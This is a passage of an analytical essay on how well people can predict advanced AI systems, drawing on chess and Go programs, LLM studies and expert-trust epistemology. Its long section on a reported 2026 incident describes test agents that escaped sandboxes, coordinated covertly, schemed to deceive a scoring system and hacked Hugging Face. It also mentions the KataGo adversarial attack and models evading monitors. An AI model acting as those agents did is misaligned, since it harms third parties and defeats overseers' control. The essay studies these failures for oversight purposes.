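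Defenders of Bostrom can reply that these examples leave out the main reason resources are useful. Money gives Sia more options, because she can later exchange it for whatever she turns out to want. If she tends to keep her options open, she may often have reason to acquire money. Gallow would answer that this depends on what she must give up to get the money and what else she could do, and his model cannot determine that for real decisions.

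Gallow's result also assumes that the agent's desires are random. He makes this assumption only to test Bostrom's argument, and he thinks it is reasonable to expect that training a system for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. If a company trains a system to finish long research projects, the system may seek computing power because research needs it, whether or not an agent with random desires would. Evidence about how particular kinds of training affect systems would therefore be more useful to overseers than a general theorem.

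Even if some tendencies are common to most goals, they may not help overseers much. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Differences like these could help an overseer decide what to guard first, but not predict confidently what she would do.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Any intelligence must obey the laws of physics, as Naam points out, so people can predict some things about a superintelligence without knowing what it wants. For example, Mars is never closer to Earth than about 55 million kilometres, so a system on Earth could not send a question there and get an answer in less than about six minutes. But such predictions rely on today's physics, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might use physical phenomena that people have not yet discovered.

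Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos also limits what any intelligence can predict. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Real minds have to rely on imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic process even a tiny error grows exponentially. After about 10 days, for example, local climate records forecast the weather better than simulations do.

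*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a simple example. An object's position in metres, *x*, changes once a second. To find the new position, an observer squares the old one and subtracts 1.9:

*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub><sup>2</sup> − 1.9.

If the object starts at 0.5, its next position is 0.25 − 1.9 = −1.65. An observer who gets the starting position wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, can predict the object's position reasonably well for 49 seconds. If she measures the start a million times more accurately, she can predict it for 74 seconds. Each tenfold improvement adds only about four seconds.

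She can also predict, without an accurate measurement, that the object will always stay between −2 and 2 metres. This limit prediction remains reliable long after she has lost track of the object. Heninger and Johnson add that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic process when they cannot predict its exact course, although in more complicated cases the statistics may also change unpredictably.

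*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes from chaos and the diminishing returns of searching more chess positions that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. This seems too strong, because many plans do not require long-range forecasts. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without predicting when somebody will open a window. Small advantages can also have large effects. The paper itself estimates that a chess player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

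Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely. It might still manipulate them well enough by responding to what they say, as a con artist does, without predicting their exact words.

Simple, closed domains limit a superintelligence because nobody can do better than perfect play. Computers have worked out the result of best play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, apart from positions where castling is still possible. Anyone who can look up these results can play such a position as well as a superintelligence could, but most useful work is neither simple nor closed.

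### Strategies that people would not recognise

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if a person cannot think of everything it might do. Deep Blue is uncontainable in this sense on the chessboard, but a person may understand its winning move if somebody shows her what happens next. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, seeing its strategy in advance would not help her, because the strategy would rely on facts she doesn't know.

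Even if a man in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house drew a perfect plan of an air conditioner by chance, he would have no reason to think it would work until he learned how pressure affects the temperature of a gas and how electricity can run a compressor.

One reason to expect a superintelligence to be strongly uncontainable is that people have often not known which important facts they were missing. This was true in the eleventh century and may be true today. The argument is especially persuasive for subjects that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. Someone who had never seen an optical illusion might not believe that a printed pattern could appear to move. There may be equally surprising ways to influence people that nobody has discovered yet.

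On the other hand, people understand some subjects well enough to rule things out. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions do not change atomic nuclei. The apparent absence of aliens on Earth is evidence, though weaker, against faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make their absence harder to explain. People today also know far more physics than people in the eleventh century did, and have tested much of it very precisely.

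An agent may therefore be strongly uncontainable in one domain but not in another. Overseers can be more confident about what a system could do with a jar of chemicals than about what it could persuade someone to do in a long conversation.

People may be able to predict a strategy's result even when they would not recognise the strategy. If the man from the eleventh century knew that people in the twentieth wanted cool houses and were good at getting what they wanted, he could correctly predict that they would have cool houses. But he could not predict the damage that some of their cooling machines would do to the ozone layer. The people who designed the machines did not foresee it either. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and chemists did not warn that these gases could destroy ozone until 1974.

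### When outcome predictions fail

A correct prediction of an outcome may leave out something very important, as it did with Wiener's bottle factory. An overseer who correctly predicts that a system will cure a disease still needs a separate prediction that it will not test drugs on people without their consent.

An overseer may also be wrong about the system's goal. Suppose a grandmaster plays chess with her six-year-old nephew and wants him to win. A spectator who assumes she is trying to win will confidently predict the wrong result. The grandmaster's skill makes the error more likely, because she knows how to lose without her nephew noticing.

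An agent's skill can also be uneven. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them to break through, so Black can draw by continuing to move the king. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule. Anyone who predicted the result from Stockfish's general strength and its evaluation of the position would be wrong. An AI system might similarly be excellent at programming but poor at judging how people would react to its plans.

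Even a very capable agent needs enough resources to succeed. A decent amateur could beat Stockfish if Stockfish started with only a king and three pawns. If two equally capable systems wanted control of the same factory, an observer could not predict that both would get it.

These predictions also assume that a system's goal is reasonably stable, and researchers have tried to measure that stability in language models. If a system's aims changed from one conversation to the next, an overseer could not use them to predict the outcome the system would eventually reach.

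### A predictable end by an unpredictable path

Yudkowsky and Soares use Vingean uncertainty to defend their prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They accept that people cannot predict how it would do so, but argue that the smarter an AI system is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward.

This does not show what goal the system is pursuing. Chess players know that Stockfish is trying to win, because its programmers built it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

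*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* discusses part of the difference between prediction and steering. If engineers train many systems to predict what a webcam pointed at the sky will show next, any that becomes good at it will predict blue, grey or black, but not plaid. The systems agree because they are all predicting the same sky. Systems that are equally good at steering don't have to agree, because they may be trying to reach different outcomes.

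The prediction that everyone will die therefore depends on a claim about most of the goals a superintelligence might have. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is likely to produce strange goals, and that a system could pursue almost any of them more effectively by using the matter and energy people need to live. This is a stronger version of Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals, so Gallow's objections apply to it. Gallow argues that the general tendencies he found are not enough to make catastrophe the default outcome, though he does not claim that superintelligence would be safe.

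*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a sceptical review in Understanding AI, divides the book's argument into three steps: people are on course to build AI systems with superhuman intelligence, those systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use it well. The book's prediction begins with "if anyone builds it", so doubts about the first step do not count against it. But a reader who thought the second step was 80% likely, and the third 80% likely given the second, would put the chance of both at only 64%. That would still be very alarming, but much less certain than Stockfish beating a novice.

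Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence might have many ways to take power, so blocking a few of them would not make people safe. This is a good reason not to demand an exact account of how a takeover would happen. But it doesn't remove doubts about whether a system would want to take power at all, since those doubts apply to every route.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an interest in the question. Their AI company, Mechanize, published the essay on its website, and they say critics think their work will destroy the world. But the prediction does lack the kind of evidence people have about chess. Stockfish has won a huge number of games, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

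It would be unreasonable to demand examples of human extinction before taking Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seriously, but researchers can look for evidence in weaker systems. For example, they can test whether training gives these systems goals that their designers did not intend, or whether the systems seek resources that they do not need for their tasks. Either result would support the argument. Finding neither would be harder to interpret, because a system that only wanted to calculate pi might also behave well while it needed people.

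## How well do people predict the AI systems that exist?

Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. People also use language models every day, which are better than most people at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. People can make predictions about all of these systems and check whether they were right.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

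On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than a professional normally would. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match four games to one.

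Many people had also predicted the wrong winner. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen the games AlphaGo won the previous October against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, but the program improved a great deal in the next five months. Someone who cannot predict a smarter player's moves may still be confident about who will win, but only if they know which player is smarter.

Even a much stronger player can fail to foresee what a weaker one will do. In the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol played a move that, by AlphaGo's estimate, a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo followed it with a series of poor moves, and Lee won.

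Professionals later learned from programs like AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than five million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that professionals played better and tried more new moves after Go programs became superhuman. This suggests that move 37 surprised people partly because of habits they could change.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn chess concepts from a stronger program, AlphaZero. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompanied its choice of one line of play over another, and kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that rarely appeared in human games.

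Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, saw how AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points, though there was one concept they did not learn.

The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the scores also measure how well the grandmasters predicted its exact moves. They became better at predicting a program that could still beat them easily, in positions where the ideas behind its moves were unfamiliar to them.

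Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and a player could gain 6 points by solving just one more puzzle in sixteen. Schut and colleagues had also discarded any pattern that the weaker program could not learn, so the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach. The grandmasters' failure to learn one concept does not prove that it was beyond them, because their lesson was short and consisted of moves rather than an explanation in words.

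AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be accurately recovered from its network. People and AlphaZero probably share these concepts because they play by the same rules and some ideas, such as king safety, help any player win. A system that did a job no human has ever done might share fewer concepts with people.

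### The amateur who beat KataGo

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human. The attacking program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late, even though a good human player would have seen it.

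One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer during play. An amateur could beat the attacking program, which could beat KataGo, which could beat any amateur who did not know the trick. No ranking of the three by strength predicts all of these results.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions with such rings. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Some defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. These attackers won about nine games in ten against the version trained on rings. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original ring attack.

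Ordinary opponents had played KataGo for years without finding this weakness. Their games were good evidence that it would beat the next ordinary opponent, but poor evidence about one looking for a flaw. The stronger player still usually wins, and people can be nearly certain that KataGo will beat a beginner who has never heard of the ring.

### Guessing where a language model will fail

Everybody knows that a game-playing program is meant to win, but language models do so many different things that users have to guess which tasks the models will do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses.

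Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked them to estimate the chance again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

Most pairs of questions were so unrelated that seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's predictions about the other. When it did, people reasoned much as they would about a person. If a model got an easy question wrong, they became less confident that it would get a hard one right, but a correct answer to the easy question barely changed their confidence. This reasoning works well for predicting people, since somebody who cannot add is unlikely to be good at calculus.

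Language models often break this pattern. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved an economics problem about saving and spending, then got a line of simple arithmetic wrong. It worked out which positions the footballers in a puzzle had swapped, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues used a formula to score how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the chance that a person gives it of answering correctly. The score is

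*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

which they averaged over many questions and divided by the highest score possible. The number *α* reflects the cost of trusting a wrong answer. If *α* is 1, a person should use the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. If *α* is 99, they should use it only when they are at least 99% sure.

| Model | Use it if 50% sure | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
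| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, ranked first of eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and last when it was very large. With a very large penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the small model Alpaca, but its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

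The effect is small, however, and the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 may be partly chance, because the scores come from only 500 random pairs of questions. The researchers also used BERT, a small language model they trained on the survey, to estimate what people would think, instead of asking people about each model's answers directly.

Survey participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas someone who has used the same model for a year knows many of its weaknesses. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. But the basic problem remains for overseers, because people have fewer chances to learn what kinds of mistakes a system makes when those mistakes are rarer.

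### Sixteen questions about one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that more capable models are easier to predict in at least one way. They asked whether an observer could infer a model's belief from some of its answers and use that belief to predict the others. Their method applies Dennett's intentional stance, with a statistical formula in place of a human observer.

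The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the models decided whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. In the second, they judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. In the third, they predicted the results of social science experiments.

For each case, the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions. Three asked, in different ways, how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, and some of these put the same choice in different words. In one version, the model was to say yes if the chance was above 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. In a third, saying yes was a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who only cares about the average result should say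 yes in all three whenever the chance is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model had a single degree of belief about each case, *z*, between 0 and 1. They predicted its yes-or-no decisions with the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *p* is the chance that the model says yes. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how it responds to one particular question. Together they determine how strong its belief must be before it is more likely to say yes than no, and *b* determines how abruptly it switches. The researchers estimated these numbers from most of the cases and tested their predictions on the rest.

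The measure of success was concordance, which is roughly how often the formula puts two cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for capable models and much lower for weaker ones. A weak model might give something a 60% probability and then reject a bet on it at good odds. The best models' choices mostly matched their stated beliefs, however the question was worded.

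An observer may not need all the questions, because for the best models, asking only for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined. The formula also made good predictions for the best models in a subject that was absent from its training examples.

This is evidence against Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. A weak model may be hard to predict because it is inconsistent, just as a beginner's chess moves can be harder to guess than a grandmaster's when one move is obviously good.

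But the experiment made prediction easier. The formula needed the model's answers to some questions about a case to predict its answers to the rest, and a deceptive model could answer those first questions falsely. The models also chose between options that the researchers had written, so they could not do something nobody had thought of. And since a formula made the predictions, the results do not show how well a person would have done.

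A model's reasoning also affected its beliefs. The researchers asked two of the models to reason about a case several times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written, so two copies of the same model could start with the same facts and reach different beliefs. The formula generally predicted an answer better from other answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning still helped.

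### Errors in long reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked more closely at what happens when models reason for longer. They distinguished two ways to be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time somebody asks a question is biased. If it gives different wrong answers, its errors have high variance. The researchers used the standard equation

error = bias² + variance,

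and gave the name error-incoherence to the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent pattern.

Researchers tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually had each model attempt the same question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were.

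Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more incoherent errors than the shorter ones, even though they were about equally accurate. The link between length and incoherence is therefore not only due to hard questions taking longer.

Larger models made fewer errors. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when a model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The larger model's incoherence is 50%, up from 25%, but its variance is half as large.

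People can predict a consistent mistake once they have seen it a few times. If a system's mistakes are inconsistent, an overseer might know that it fails 2% of the time but not what it will do when it fails. Averaging several attempts reduces the problem. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers. But an overseer cannot average several attempts at an action that happens only once, such as sending a payment.

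The results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who mostly studied short decisions, because a capable model can be consistent when it answers at once and less consistent after an hour of work. Most tests in both studies were much shorter than the jobs companies now give to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own.

Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that systems will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they note that training did not reward the wrong thing in their tests, and that consistent errors might have become the larger problem if it had.

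People may be able to predict how often failures will happen even when individual failures are hard to foresee. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 29 tests of whether they had harmful motives, could cause serious harm and could escape monitoring. They multiplied the three results to give each model a risk score. Then they put the models in 400 simulated situations and counted how often each model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

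The correlation between the risk scores and the models' average failure rates was 0.84, so the scores accounted for about 70% of the differences between models. When the researchers tried to predict how a particular model would do in a particular kind of situation, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the differences. The tests were therefore better at identifying dangerous models than at predicting where those models would go wrong, and they could not predict what a model would do in any single case.

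### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

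According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the internet. The agents could install software through an internal service. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests advanced AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

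Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. To pass, an agent had to break into a program in a particular way and bring back a secret code, but some of the programs had no weakness that allowed this. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. One found it could use the software service to leave messages for other agents. Another agent found the messages and wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

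Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring system would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so hundreds spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

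As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included the check that the agents anticipated, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

### Which predictions failed

Nobody at OpenAI had predicted the agents' exact actions, but this was not the main problem. The company was running the test to find out what the models could do, so it must have expected some surprises. It would not have mattered if an agent had found a clever, unforeseen way into a test program.

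OpenAI correctly predicted that the agents would try to pass the test but, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, did not foresee the consequences. The agents broke into another company's computers in their effort to pass. OpenAI presumably also expected a useful measurement of their skill, but it did not get one for the impossible tasks.

The most serious failure was in limit prediction. OpenAI had expected the agents to stay in their sandboxes, off the internet and out of contact with one another, whatever else they did. The agents crossed all three limits, and OpenAI's staff did not realise it at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company did not know about the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face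 announced it.

People also had trouble explaining the attack afterwards. The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a later summary that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scoring system worked so they could trick it. Some did want solutions to particular tasks.

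The true reason for the attack would have been hard to guess in advance because it depended on the agents' misunderstanding of the scoring. An observer who used the intentional stance and assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have expected them to submit their codes and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would have had to know both what the agents wanted and how they misunderstood the scoring.

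### Intelligence, numbers or a poor setup?

Superior intelligence explains part of what happened. The agents found weaknesses that the software service's makers did not know about, and OpenAI's engineers could block only the routes they had thought of. After an earlier group of agents took control of the service, OpenAI repaired it on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.

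But these agents were not superintelligent, and they made a basic mistake about their own test. A security expert could understand each of the methods that OpenAI describes. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents used a concept that humans cannot understand.

The number of agents also made a large difference. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose each one had only a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would do so is

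1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 86%.

A researcher who watched a hundred of these agents beforehand would probably have seen no sign of what happened. A single message board changed what hundreds of agents were doing, so their actions were no longer independent. METR found that together they achieved things none of them could have managed alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

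The agents were also hard to follow because they sent so many messages, nearly ten a minute. Someone reading one message a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The setup was the most avoidable cause. OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not complete and connected them all to the same service. OpenAI's report also lists earlier warnings. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet. A few days later, agents in training began leaving notes for each other, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet. Staff noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alarm led other staff to a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

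After the failure in early July, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. The experimental model was trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it may have learned to look for them. People of ordinary intelligence could have put these facts together, but the right people did not learn them in time.

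Warnings look clearer afterwards, and the report does not show how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI itself accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

The evidence also has gaps. OpenAI chose the period that METR would investigate and could remove confidential information from METR's report. The investigators spent six days at the company and did not examine whether its safeguards were adequate. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. Another asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. As that refusal shows, a prediction that is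 correct about most of a group may be wrong about one of its members.

The breach is weak evidence that human brains are too limited to predict AI systems, because better-informed people could probably have predicted that some agents would try to escape, although not how. The breach is stronger evidence against basing a limit prediction on the belief that people have found every vulnerability in a piece of software.

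Companies other than OpenAI have this problem too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents that left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Given that many cases, a company that gives thousands of persistent agents an impossible task should expect some of them to look for a way out of their sandboxes.

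## Can people who cannot follow a system's reasoning judge whether it is predictable?

Before a company releases an AI system, somebody has to decide whether people can predict its behaviour well enough. According to the argument from human cognitive limits, nobody could decide this reliably for a superintelligence, because nobody could follow its reasoning. But people often judge things they can't follow, as patients do when they choose surgeons without knowing how to operate.

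### A novice and two experts

The problem is much older than computers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, without knowing enough about the subject to judge for himself.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, the experts' qualifications, their interests and biases, and their past records. He was writing about people, but an overseer who asks two AI systems whether a third is safe is in much the same position.

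Novices usually can't check an expert's premises or tell how well those premises support the conclusion. But they can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. An AI system that had learned to be convincing could also seem better informed than it is.

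Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. In his analysis, the weight of two approvals, from reviewers *X* and *Y*, is

[P(*X* approves, if safe) / P(*X* approves, if unsafe)] × [P(*Y* approves, if safe and *X* approves) / P(*Y* approves, if unsafe and *X* approves)].

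Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of safe plans and 30% of unsafe ones, and half of all plans are safe. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is safe from 50% to 75%. If a second reviewer always copies the first, its approval adds no information and the chance stays at 75%. If the second reviewer is just as accurate but makes its mistakes independently, its approval raises the chance to 90%. Two copies of a language model may not always agree, but they had the same training and probably share many blind spots.

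Interests are often easier for a novice to check. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An overseer has a similar reason to be careful with a company's assessment of its own product and with an AI system's assessment of whether people should switch it off.

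Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for everyone later. For example, in 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to look up and see. If the same person is right about many such questions, novices can conclude that she knows something they don't, even if they never learn any astronomy.

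Overseers can judge how predictable a system is without following its reasoning, by checking how often forecasts of its behaviour are right. Before each run, one person writes down what the system will achieve and which limits it will stay within, and afterwards another person checks the result. The checker must be able to recognise a failure, which is easy if the system crashes and much harder if it adds a flaw to a million lines of code without any obvious sign.

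Overseers also have to decide which past cases are similar enough to the new one to count as evidence, and this can take the expertise they lack. Most people know that an astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is little guide to her skill at picking shares. It is less obvious whether a system's record on short programming tasks is any guide to how it will behave when it runs a company's computers for a month.

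### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who does not know every step that matters for judging its result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know every such step. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, and Schmidt and Blatt apply his definition to the advanced computer systems now used in nearly every part of life.

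In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain that a person can fail to know a computation's steps in two ways. The computer may produce and discard the steps too quickly for anyone to see, or it may keep them all but produce more than anyone has time to check. Somebody who understood a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that only displays "hello world", but nobody could do so for a program with a trillion steps.

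A process can be essentially opaque even if every step is as easy as adding two digits. Opacity therefore differs from cognitive closure, in which a person cannot form a concept they need. Overseers of a superintelligence would certainly face opacity, whoever is right about closure, and users of today's language models already do.

Nobody could trust a weather forecast if people could trust only results they had checked step by step. Durán and Formanek justify trust without such checking through a version of process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Goldman introduced in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A machine that made a good cup today because it is reliable will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine that made one by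 luck probably won't.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have reasons to believe that it is, and they suggest four sources. Scientists can test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements. They can build several different models and see whether they give the same result. They can also look at how often similar simulations have succeeded and failed, and ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself.

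Each of these methods must also be reliable, and so must whatever people use to check it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. In practice, engineers usually stop at something they can observe, such as whether a bridge stands up.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms more generally, but some of the original checks are hard to apply to AI systems. A climate simulation is supposed to solve known equations, while nobody has an equation for what a language model should do. Comparing several models is also less useful if companies trained them on much the same text, because the models' agreement, like that of the guru's followers, may not be independent.

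A reliable system can be unpredictable. A pocket calculator is very reliable, but someone who can't multiply large numbers won't know what it is about to display. An overseer needs a reliable way to predict what the system will do. If they predict that it won't leave its sandbox tomorrow because it never has before, they need to know how often that kind of reasoning turns out to be right.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

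Suppose a system completes 3,000 runs without a failure. If the chance of failure in each run were *p*, and the runs were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how large *p* can be before this chance drops below 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software that controls simulated robots, gives the general formula:

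upper bound = 1 − *δ*<sup>1/*N*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of clean runs and *δ* is 0.05 for a 95% bound. With 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
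| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system never fails in testing, overseers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a bound of roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. To be that confident that the system would fail less than once in a billion runs, they would need about three billion runs without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

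Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the failure. A company might accept 1,000 badly worded emails in a million, but not 1,000 payments to strangers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) presents a theorem about tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials the testers can run, finding none gives them no useful information, however varied their prompts are. They may do better by also counting borderline cases, which are more common. Airlines similarly learn from near misses.

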